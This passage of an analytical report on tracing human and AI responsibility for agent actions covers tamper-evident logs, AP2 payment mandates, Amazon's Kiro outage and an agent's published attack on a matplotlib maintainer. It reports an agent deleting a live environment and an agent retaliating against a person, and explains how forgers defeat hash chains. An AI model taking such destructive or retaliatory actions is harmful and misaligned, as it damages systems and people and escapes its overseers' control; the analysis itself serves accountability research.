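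*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) points out that a record of task B following task A cannot explain why the workflow went to B instead of C. To explain that, the record must identify at least the model version, the input, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. Alnasir considers PROV-AGENT a concrete step in this direction, but one aimed mainly at models that take prompts, which many classifiers and simulations do not. The threshold also matters for responsibility because a person often sets it, as with a €25,000 limit above which payments go to a manager.

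Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, make a different criticism, that provenance models such as PROV-AGENT do not treat a request, the response and the person's assessment of it as one unit. Their system does this for an AI assistant in programming notebooks, and also stores the code and any error message that the person had in front of them when they asked. They tried it on 35 students with four assignments each and recorded about 800 interactions. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the student never used the assistant. The researchers could not tell from the interaction log whether these students were doing well alone or were stuck and not asking, so they used the record of which notebook cells had run without errors. A log is ambiguous in the same way when an agent's supervisor never intervenes, and a second record of what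 the supervisor was doing at the time may be the only way to interpret it.

### Altering one entry in a hash chain

An administrator with access to the database could delete a link from a provenance graph or change a rejection into an approval. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people detect the change. The simplest design is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The log stores a hash with each entry, computed from the entry and the previous hash:

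`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is entry number i, `h_i` is its hash, and the two bars mean that the software joins the texts before hashing them. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, `h_0`.

Take a log with three entries. In `e_1`, the agent proposes a payment of €24,000. In `e_2`, the clerk rejects it. In `e_3`, the agent pays anyway. The company would rather blame the clerk, so someone changes "rejects" in `e_2` to "approves". An auditor checks the log by recomputing each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, then comparing the result with the stored hash for that entry. The outcome depends on how thorough the forger was:

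| What the forger changed | Check of `h_1` | Check of `h_2` | Check of `h_3` | Comparison with an outside copy of `h_3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `e_2` only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| `e_2` and `h_2` | Passes | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| `e_2`, `h_2` and `h_3` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Differs |

If the forger changes only the entry, it no longer matches its hash, `h_2`. Recomputing `h_2` fixes that mismatch but creates another at `h_3`, which was computed from the original `h_2`. Because the hash function requires no secret, the forger can recompute every hash to the end of the log, which then passes every internal check. The auditor can then detect the forgery only by comparing the last hash with a copy that the company had earlier stored where it could not alter it, such as with the auditor or a public service.

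Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone removes `e_3` and `h_3`, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, with no record of the payment. An outside copy of `h_3` would again expose the deletion, but outside copies protect only the entries up to the latest lodged hash. A company that lodges a hash every midnight can therefore rewrite that day's entries until then.

Hashes, even when copied, cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the software had failed to log the clerk's rejection, the chain would have run from the proposal to the payment without a gap, because each hash covers only what is in the log. A missed intervention would leave no gap either. A chain also preserves false entries, for example if the agent writes "approved by clerk" when the clerk has done nothing.

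The software also writes the log's timestamps, and they may also have been wrong from the start. A hash lodged at noon shows that the entries it covers existed by noon, but not that an approval marked 09:41 existed at 09:41.

### The log in "Right to History"

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, where no provider keeps a central log. Zhang built a program, PunkGo, to produce this record using a Merkle tree instead of a hash chain. PunkGo hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, is left. A change to any entry changes the root.

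A Merkle tree, unlike a hash chain, lets someone prove that an entry is in the log without producing the rest. The proof consists of the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry to the root. For a log of 10,000 entries, that means 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, whereas a chain has to be checked entry by entry. A similar proof shows that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure.

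An agent submits each action to a central program, the kernel. The kernel checks that the agent has permission to take that type of action on that target, deducts the action's charge from the agent's budget, logs the action and returns a receipt. The owner can also set rules that hold certain actions until a person responds. The kernel logs the request when the hold begins. If the person approves, the kernel checks the agent's permissions again, in case they changed during the wait, and then logs both the action and the response. If the person rejects the action, the kernel logs the rejection and still deducts 20% of the charge, so that the agent cannot keep sending requests without using up its budget. A request that times out has the same effect as a rejection, so an investigator would want the entry to state which happened. Older versions of Claude Code created a similar ambiguity by logging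 failed prompts as refusals.

Zhang measured the costs on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7 processor:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Logging an observation | 0.67 ms (median) |
| Logging a creation, change or execution | About 1.3 ms (median) |
| Throughput | About 390 to 450 actions per second |
| Processing an approval | 2.2 ms (median of 8 trials, without the person's thinking time) |
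| Processing a rejection | 1.4 ms (median of 8 trials, likewise) |
| Producing a proof from 10,000 entries | 19 ms |

This overhead is trivial for one person's agent, which might take a few thousand actions a day. The current code handles larger logs poorly because it loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. To test tamper detection, Zhang bypassed the kernel and changed the third of five entries directly in the database. The proof for that entry then failed against the original root.

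That test works only if somebody still has the original root. A person with full administrator rights can stop the kernel, edit the database and build a new tree, and Zhang says the system is not designed to defend against this. On a computer that one person owns and runs, the administrator may also be the person most likely to want a different history. The kernel can export signed roots for an outside party to keep, but the system does not yet include a service for this.

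Zhang's completeness guarantee also covers only permitted actions. In one test, an agent submitted twenty actions, five of them outside its permissions. The kernel logged the fifteen permitted ones and, as designed, left no trace of the other five. An agent that repeatedly tried to reach forbidden files could therefore leave the same log as one that never tried. Nian and colleagues found the same gap in ordinary traces. Zhang suggests logging refused attempts as an option.

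The guarantee covers only actions that agents submit. The agent, not the kernel, runs commands and reports the results. The kernel checks the format of each report but not whether it is true, and a command that the agent ran but never reported would leave no entry. The hold for commands also seems weaker because the report has to include the command's exit code, which exists only once the command has finished. A person who receives the request may therefore be approving a command that has already run.

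An append-only log can also conflict with a person's legal right to have data erased. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key on request, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the hashes intact. PunkGo does not do this yet.

### What a buyer signs in the Agent Payments Protocol

A log kept by an agent's owner is of limited use to a shop that doesn't know the owner or the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead gives each party to a purchase a signed document to check and keep. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version focused on card purchases with the buyer present. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases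 that an agent makes while the buyer is away.

The signed documents are called mandates, and each purchase has two. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money, such as the buyer's digital wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. It states the amount, the payee and the means of payment, such as a card. Before either mandate is final, the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price. Both final mandates contain a hash of that signed checkout, so nobody can use the approval for one basket to pay for another. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash of the mandate they accepted or refused.

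The agent drafts the mandates but cannot sign them for the buyer. It passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that displays the content, confirms the buyer's identity (for instance with a fingerprint) and obtains consent. The surface must run on ordinary code without a language model because AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message diverts an agent from its task.

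When the buyer is present, the trusted surface shows the finished checkout and the buyer approves that exact purchase. This produces a pair of closed mandates, meaning they apply to one transaction.

When the buyer will be absent, the trusted surface shows limits instead, and the buyer's approval creates open mandates. These can specify acceptable products and merchants, a maximum price, a total budget, a range of dates and how often the agent may pay. They also contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in closed mandates, signs them with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies must check that the purchase is within the limits, and must treat any limit their software does not recognise as a failed check.

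In AP2's worked example, the open mandates allow one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one merchant, for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent's closed payment mandate is for $199. An investigator could see what the buyer allowed, what the agent chose, and which key signed each part. Because an open mandate is a standing permission that accompanies the action it permits, it is a clear improvement on a permission event in a coding agent's log, which may show only that some earlier rule applied.

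A purchase can also change from one mode to the other. If the merchant can't tell whether a checkout satisfies the limits, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the final version. AP2 recommends, but does not require, that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows and that shopping agents give buyers a way to manage active ones. If a buyer withdraws approval before the agent pays, the only evidence may be in the shopping agent's own records.

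### What the mandates could settle in a dispute

To use the mandates as evidence, someone has to bring both of them together with both receipts. The specification then requires five checks:

1. The checkout mandate passes the same tests that the merchant had to apply, including any limits the buyer set.
2. The hash of the merchant's signed checkout, computed afresh, is correct.
3. The checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate.
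4. The payment mandate is valid and refers to the same checkout.
5. The payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

Signed mandates should make some disputes easy to resolve. If a buyer claims that the shop sent the wrong model, the signed checkout shows which model the shop agreed to sell. If the agent paid $230 under a $200 limit, the mandates fail the checks, and AP2 required the companies that accepted them to notice. If the agent bought overpriced trainers within the limit because a web page misled it, the mandates will support the merchant. AP2 allows for bad choices by agents and relies on the limits to cap the loss. *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use the mandates within UCP, a related shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business.

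AP2 goes further and claims that mandates that pass its five checks can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". A signature shows only that someone with the key signed the text. It is evidence of what the user saw only if the trusted surface displayed that text properly. In AP2's example of an approval request, the wording for the confirmation screen (an adult Holland Lop rabbit, $150) and the mandate to be signed are separate pieces of data, and the five checks don't compare them.

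The strength of the evidence also depends on whose key signs. In one of AP2's arrangements, the trusted surface signs with the key of a digital credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the buyer. In the other, the agent's provider runs the trusted surface and signs with its own key. This is simpler, but if the buyer later says the provider never asked for approval, the main evidence of consent is the provider's own signature. Zhao's point about approval logs applies here too, since a record is stronger evidence when the party it might discredit did not write it.

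The mandates also leave out the conversation that led to them. AP2 does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants, but if the buyer will be absent at the time of purchase, it requires the agent to repeat its understanding back and the buyer to confirm it. If the buyer asked for size 8 but approved a mandate for size 9 without noticing, the signed evidence will show size 9. The original request would be in the agent's trace, if the trace was saved.

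Assembling the evidence may take some effort, because the merchant has the checkout mandate and the payment companies have the payment mandate. AP2 separates them for privacy, so that the merchant doesn't need the card details and the card network doesn't need the shopping list. The shopping agent can supply both, but payment companies can't yet request the checkout mandate automatically. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents, how a dispute should proceed or who bears the loss. It is meant to provide supporting evidence for payment networks, which will write their own liability rules.

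Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, around the release of version 0.2. Two of the alliance's working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are now standardising it, and the latest specification and code are still in a public GitHub repository. Neither the specification nor the documentation mentions a real dispute in which anyone relied on the mandates. It is therefore unclear how a card network or a court would treat them, particularly when the only signature for the buyer came from the agent's provider.

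## Amazon's Kiro outage and the dispute over user error

In February 2026, a dispute became public over what people had authorised an agent to do before an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025, and that Kiro had chosen to delete the system and rebuild it. Amazon responded that the cause was user error. It has not published an internal review that could show who allowed what.

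### The outage as a timeline

The Financial Times (FT) attributed its account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that account and Amazon's statements. The "Basis" column in this table shows whether an entry comes from Amazon, comes from unnamed staff cited by the FT, or has no source.

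| Time | Event | Basis | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | An engineer has "broader permissions than expected" | Amazon | Who granted them, when, and whether the engineer knew |
| Before the outage | Someone keeps or changes Kiro's default, which is to ask before every action | Unknown | The setting during this run |
| Mid-December 2025 | Engineers let Kiro make certain changes | FT | The task and the wording of the instruction |
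| Same run | Kiro works with the engineer's permissions | FT | Whether anyone considered giving it fewer |
| Same run | Kiro chooses to "delete and recreate the environment" | FT | The commands, and whether anyone saw them first |
| Same run | The change goes ahead without a second person's approval | FT | Why the usual requirement did not apply |
| Same run | AWS Cost Explorer fails in one of two regions in mainland China | Amazon | The exact time |
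| Unknown | Someone notices and starts the repair | Unknown | Whether anyone could have stopped the deletion |
| About 13 hours after the failure | The service returns | FT | Amazon's own figure (it calls the event "brief") |
| Afterwards | AWS posts an internal review | FT | Its contents |
| Afterwards | AWS makes peer review mandatory for access to production, meaning its live systems | Amazon | The date and the rule it replaced |

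The most important missing fact is whether Kiro was set to ask for authorisation before the deletion. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, an AWS spokesperson says that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that it asks for authorisation by default, but this doesn't establish how it was set during this run. If the default was on, somebody presumably approved the deletion, perhaps without reading it. If somebody had turned it off, the deletion ran on a standing permission. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests a standing permission, but the remark covered two incidents and is too vague to settle the point. A log with a source field like Claude Code's could show whether a person or a setting had allowed the deletion.

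Later summaries have made the record less clear. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". Readers would probably take this to mean that Kiro bypassed a control, but according to the Financial Times, engineers allowed it to make changes and its permissions covered the deletion. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says two people normally approve Kiro's changes, while The Decoder says the engineer normally needs one other person's approval. Both could be describing the same rule, with Gizmodo including the engineer in its count.

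### Amazon's account

Amazon replied on its website on 20 February in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The company blamed "misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action.

This is a serious argument, because firms restrict access to guard against mistakes by both people and programs. If one account can delete a live system without a second check, a mistyped command or a faulty script can do as much damage as an agent, and narrower permissions protect against all three. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes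 are more common with AI tools, but its published statements include no figures on this.

Amazon stresses that the outage did little harm. It interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The extent of the harm matters in deciding how much anyone should have to answer for, but not in determining what caused the outage.

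The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so Amazon is not denying that an outage occurred.

The body of Amazon's reply does not name Kiro, mention a deletion or say how long the outage lasted. TechTarget noted that Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post, complains that there is no timeline, root cause analysis or account of Kiro's permissions. The complaint about missing detail is right, but the headline's accusation of a cover-up goes beyond the evidence.

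### The account from staff and critics

An agent asked to fix a problem chooses how to do it, including whether to delete anything, while a script runs the commands its author chose. Amazon's comparison with any developer tool leaves out this important difference.

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A firm gives an engineer broad permissions partly because it trusts that person to know when not to use them. Nobody has shown that Kiro, which received the same permissions, had comparable judgement. Approval by a second person could have made up for this, but the engineers did not need it in either incident, as they normally would have. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is true, the criticism applies to whoever decided how Amazon's staff could use these agents.

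Amazon's managers also wanted staff to use the company's AI tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon set a target of 80% weekly use and closely tracked adoption. An engineer who let Kiro do the work was therefore doing what the company encouraged, which gave the company more reason to limit what Kiro could delete.

Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Gizmodo replied that an agent made this error, even though a person could have made the same one. This is a fair objection to the word "coincidence", but it does not show that agents make such errors more often than people do.

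The Decoder also argues that adding safeguards only after the outage is hard to reconcile with blaming user error. I think this would be weak evidence in any dispute, since peer review catches human errors too. American courts generally refuse to treat later safety measures as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging them. It matters more whether such changes already needed a colleague's approval in December. If they normally did, it is odd that Amazon later announced mandatory peer review as a new safeguard. Perhaps the requirement was a custom that the software did not enforce, or the engineer's role was exempt.

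### Three causes and the duties behind them

Kiro's action, the engineer's permissions and the missing approval can all pass the but-for test. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the environment would have stayed in place. The test concerns what would have happened that day, and nobody has suggested that the engineer was about to delete the environment by hand, so it doesn't matter here that another tool could have done the same damage. If the engineer's permissions had been as narrow as Amazon expected, the deletion would presumably have failed. If a second person had been required to approve the change and had refused, Kiro could not have gone ahead.

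The missing approval is the least certain of the three because the second person might have said yes. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when they saw one. A colleague reviewing a change to a live system would probably be more careful, but how much more is unknown.

The decision to give Kiro the task also passes the test, and the 80% target might too. Researchers have methods for giving each cause a numerical share, but these would not show who should have acted differently. Anyone who calls one of these steps "the cause" must rely on a view about who should have.

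Calling the outage user error implies that the people who set up or used the account had a duty to keep its permissions narrow. Calling it an AI error implies that Kiro's developers had a duty to stop the tool from deleting a live system, even when its permissions allowed it. Blaming the missing approval puts the duty on the managers who decide how changes reach production. A company can reasonably expect its staff to meet all three duties, so the explanations are compatible unless someone insists on a single cause.

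All the duties in this case fell on people at Amazon, which developed Kiro, employed the engineer, controlled access and set the rules for review. A customer who could not open Cost Explorer would therefore have had a complaint against Amazon whichever explanation of the outage was right. The choice of cause matters more to the engineer and to Amazon's sales of Kiro to other firms. If one of those firms had the same outage, it would be the "user" in "user error" and might have to bear the loss.

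### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest human for a system's failure, even if that person had little control over the system. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected, though their experience with automated flight had left them poorly prepared to do so.

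The phrase "user error" has some of this effect because it directs attention to a person and away from a product that Amazon sells. It is also unclear who the user was. The engineer had the permissions, but employees often do not set their own. If an administrator misconfigured the role, the engineer may not have known that Kiro could delete the environment and would have had little control over that risk.

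On the public evidence, the moral crumple zone describes Amazon's choice of words better than its treatment of the engineer. Amazon did not name the engineer, and it described the error as a fault in access controls, not carelessness. It also changed the review rules for production access, which suggests it did not think one employee was the whole problem. And if the engineer had knowingly switched off Kiro's authorisation prompts, some of the blame would be deserved.

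*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller incident in which the user was more clearly responsible. Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to mix up what was real and what it could safely delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

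Grigorev had decided how much to delegate, and he accepted the blame in his own account of the incident, although one can still argue that Claude Code should have stopped before deleting a database. At Amazon, by contrast, different people may have chosen the permissions, the agent's settings and the review rule, and the engineer has not given a public account.

### The reference removed in March 2026

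A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document for a meeting about the problems. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits this account to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, while Nolan credits the report of the deletion to CNBC.

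Amazon published another correction on 11 March (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). In it, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code and AWS played no part. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. This failure may explain the size of the outage, but if the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice, the advice also passes the but-for test.

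Amazon's post does not address the deleted reference. The deletion could have been innocent, since an editor who learned that AI had played a part in only one incident would have had good reason to remove a line blaming it for a pattern. However, Amazon's count covers outages from about one week, while the deleted line concerned a much longer period, so the count does not show that the line was wrong.

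Other documents suggest that managers were worried about AI-assisted work. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews before each deployment. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV's report and Amazon's denial can both be true if the two reviews apply to every change, whether or not AI helped make it.

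The deletion was a human input to the record of these incidents. The document's version history could show who removed the line and when, but finding out why would probably require asking that person or reading messages sent at the time.

### What the internal review would have to show

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon never shared the review of the December outage publicly. To resolve the factual disagreements, the review would need to include:

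- the instruction that the engineer gave Kiro, and the information Kiro had about whether the environment was live
- Kiro's authorisation setting, who had chosen it, and any prompt that the engineer saw before the deletion
- the history of the engineer's role, with the intended permissions beside the actual ones
- the rule on second approvals in December, and any exemption from it
- the times of the deletion, the first alert, any attempt to stop Kiro and each step of the recovery

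The most useful fact for deciding between the two accounts would be whether the same engineer would have needed a colleague's approval to delete the environment by hand. If so, using Kiro removed a safeguard, and Amazon's claim that manual action could have caused the same problem would be misleading. If not, Amazon would be right that the weakness in its controls did not depend on AI.

The role's history would show who made the "user error." An administrator may have granted the wrong permissions, or the engineer may have asked for more than the job required. The permissions may also have matched Amazon's written policy, in which case nobody misconfigured anything and the policy itself allowed too much access.

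The recovery times could reveal another reason the outage lasted so long. Deleting an environment may take minutes, and with a tested backup, AWS might have restored it well before 13 hours had passed. If the lack of one slowed recovery, whoever was responsible for backups contributed to the length of the outage, though not to its start.

Even a complete review of this outage could not show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon would have to compare many changes that agents and engineers made with similar permissions on similar systems to find out. The review also could not settle whether Kiro should refuse to delete a live system when its user has permission to delete it. That is a product design decision, and Amazon's customers may reasonably want something different from what its engineers want.

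## Inferring the human part from outside

Amazon has the records of its outage, though it hasn't published them. When an agent's operator is anonymous or committing a crime, whoever holds the logs has strong reasons to hide them. Outsiders must then estimate what people did from the agent's visible activity, mostly its timing and volume. The target of an agent's attack tried this in February 2026. A few months earlier, Anthropic had done it for a spying campaign run through its own product.

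### A 59-hour block of activity

An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it because the project wants a human involved in new contributions and because he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally, and later an apology. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh took it as obvious that software had written and uploaded the attack, but he could not tell whether a person had told it to.

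The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people install on their own machines, so no central provider had a log of the whole run. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. Somebody might have asked for the attack or written a rule about retaliation into the file. Milder instructions, combined with the agent's own edits, might also have led to the attack.

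Shambaugh appealed for help, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for a continuous 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into this period. He also sorted the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so the result probably reflected when American users were awake.

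Nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours without sleep, so the pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work. Shambaugh makes the stronger claim that it is good evidence the agent was acting autonomously, but that depends on what "autonomously" means. An operator could have taken a few seconds to send an instruction before the block began or during it. GitHub would have no record of the instruction, because operators instruct their agents privately.

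The limit can be put in terms of probability. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

`odds after = odds before × P(activity | no instruction) / P(activity | instruction at the start)`

An agent told on Tuesday to retaliate against anyone who rejects its code would then run by itself on the same schedule as an agent without that instruction. The 59-hour pattern of activity is about equally likely in both cases, so it barely changes the odds that someone gave the instruction. It is strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, since the pattern would be very unlikely in that case.

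Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Behind the Prompt*. They conjecture that for any single post an agent might write unprompted, an operator could have written a private instruction that would produce the same text at the same time. If so, an observer who has only the text, timing, votes and replies can't tell whether the post was prompted. They allow one partial exception. If an agent reacts to an unforeseen event faster than a person could compose and send an instruction, it more likely acted on its own, but a slow reaction doesn't show whether it did.

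If an agent reacts quickly to a rejection, its operator probably didn't send it a new instruction, but may have given it one earlier. An operator who had already written "answer every rejection with an attack" into the agent's settings would not need to send anything when the rejection came.

### Timing tests on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, opened in January 2026 and has given researchers thousands of agents to compare. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, and MJ Rathbun had spent some time on the forum. Within days of the opening, agents seemed to be founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity, and readers wanted to know how much of this people had staged.

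In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule, on Moltbook every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person who prompts an agent between heartbeats makes its posting less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. The study labels agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

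Li could classify only the 18% of agents (9,838 of 55,932) that had posted at least five times. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. None of the famous stories began with an agent that was clearly autonomous by this measure.

Three invented agents illustrate how the labels can go wrong (the CoV here uses the population standard deviation):

| Hours between posts | CoV | Li's label | What happened |
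|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | Autonomous | Nobody intervened |
| 4, 4, 0.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.43 | Autonomous | The owner ordered the fourth post |
| 4, 4, 4, 48, 4 | 1.38 | Human-influenced | Nobody intervened, but the owner's laptop was off for two days |

The label applies to an agent's whole history, so a reader can infer little from it about any one post. In the second row, the owner ordered the post that people would most want to ask about, but the agent is still labeled autonomous.

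The third row may describe a large error in the study. A security breach took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, although the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Any agent that posted before and after the outage would have one very long interval between posts. Li reports removing only intervals shorter than one second. If the outage stayed in the data, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for thirteen days, apart from one gap of 48 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.15. The method would label it human-influenced even though no human had changed its schedule.

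Li had no posts of known origin, so the main check on the method was the outage. The reset forced every agent's owner to reconnect it. Of the agents that posted in the next six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li takes this as confirmation that people had come back first and prompted them. Elsewhere, Li writes that agents on a heartbeat resumed before human operators re-engaged, and reports that the autonomous share over the first few days was 47.9%, the highest of the whole period. The two figures cover different spans and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. Li did the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

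Other research on the same forum suggests that irregular timing is a poor sign of human involvement. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data. Ninety-nine of them were irregular by its own threshold, a CoV of 0.7, yet the paper concludes that they were evidently automated, since many acted more than once a minute. The busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. This measure differs slightly from Li's, which leaves out comments because agents often write them in reply to others.

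In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that perfectly regular posting around the clock can settle that an account is automated, but treats irregular posting only as evidence of human involvement. Lewis notes that an automated agent may also post irregularly because other agents mention it, its requests are limited or its owner has run out of credit. Speed may be a better test than rhythm. One agent Lewis studied posted two comments of over 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second. Nobody could have typed them one after the other in that time, although someone could have prepared both and let a script submit them.

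Automation should be distinguished from autonomy because a script can carry out a person's plan. Li found four accounts that together wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, typically 12 seconds apart when they replied to the same post. Li attributes the accounts to a single human controller, although the variety of their texts is evidence against this. If Li is right, software produced every comment according to one person's plan, and that person carried out almost none of the individual steps.

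People can also influence an agent without prompting it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared their topics, values, emotional tone and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had written no public description for the agent. The researchers could not see owners' private settings files, so some of the resemblance could be deliberate. The rest presumably came from everyday use, and a decision timeline would not record it because it involved no decision by the owner.

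### The operator's account

About a week after the attack on Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub. The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. Taken literally, one sentence of the denial is an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences suggest that the word "not" is missing.

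Even if all of this is true, the operator had made an important decision by letting the agent speak in public without review. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". This standing permission, together with the instruction to write about its dealings on GitHub, covers a post about a rejected contribution, though it doesn't mention attacking anyone.

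The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to hold strong opinions, push back against bullying, support free speech and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the usual tricks for getting a model to misbehave.

He then gave his own odds for what had happened:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he lists | What could test it |
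|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% | Long, researched posts appeared too quickly for manual work, and their style differs from the operator's | The agent's full session logs |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout the block and might have wanted attention | The operator's messages to the agent |
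| A person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people were behind much of Moltbook | The model providers' logs |

These estimates come only from Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, but giving odds suits the evidence better than giving a verdict. He counts it in favour of the first explanation that the operator's copy of SOUL.md matches the one the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. However, the operator could also upload to the agent's blog, so both copies may come from the same person, which would make the match weaker evidence.

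For the third explanation, he cites Li's study as showing that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots. Li's figure is a share of the agents with at least five posts, only about 18% of the agents in the study. The 54% also includes agents whose owners may only have prompted them occasionally.

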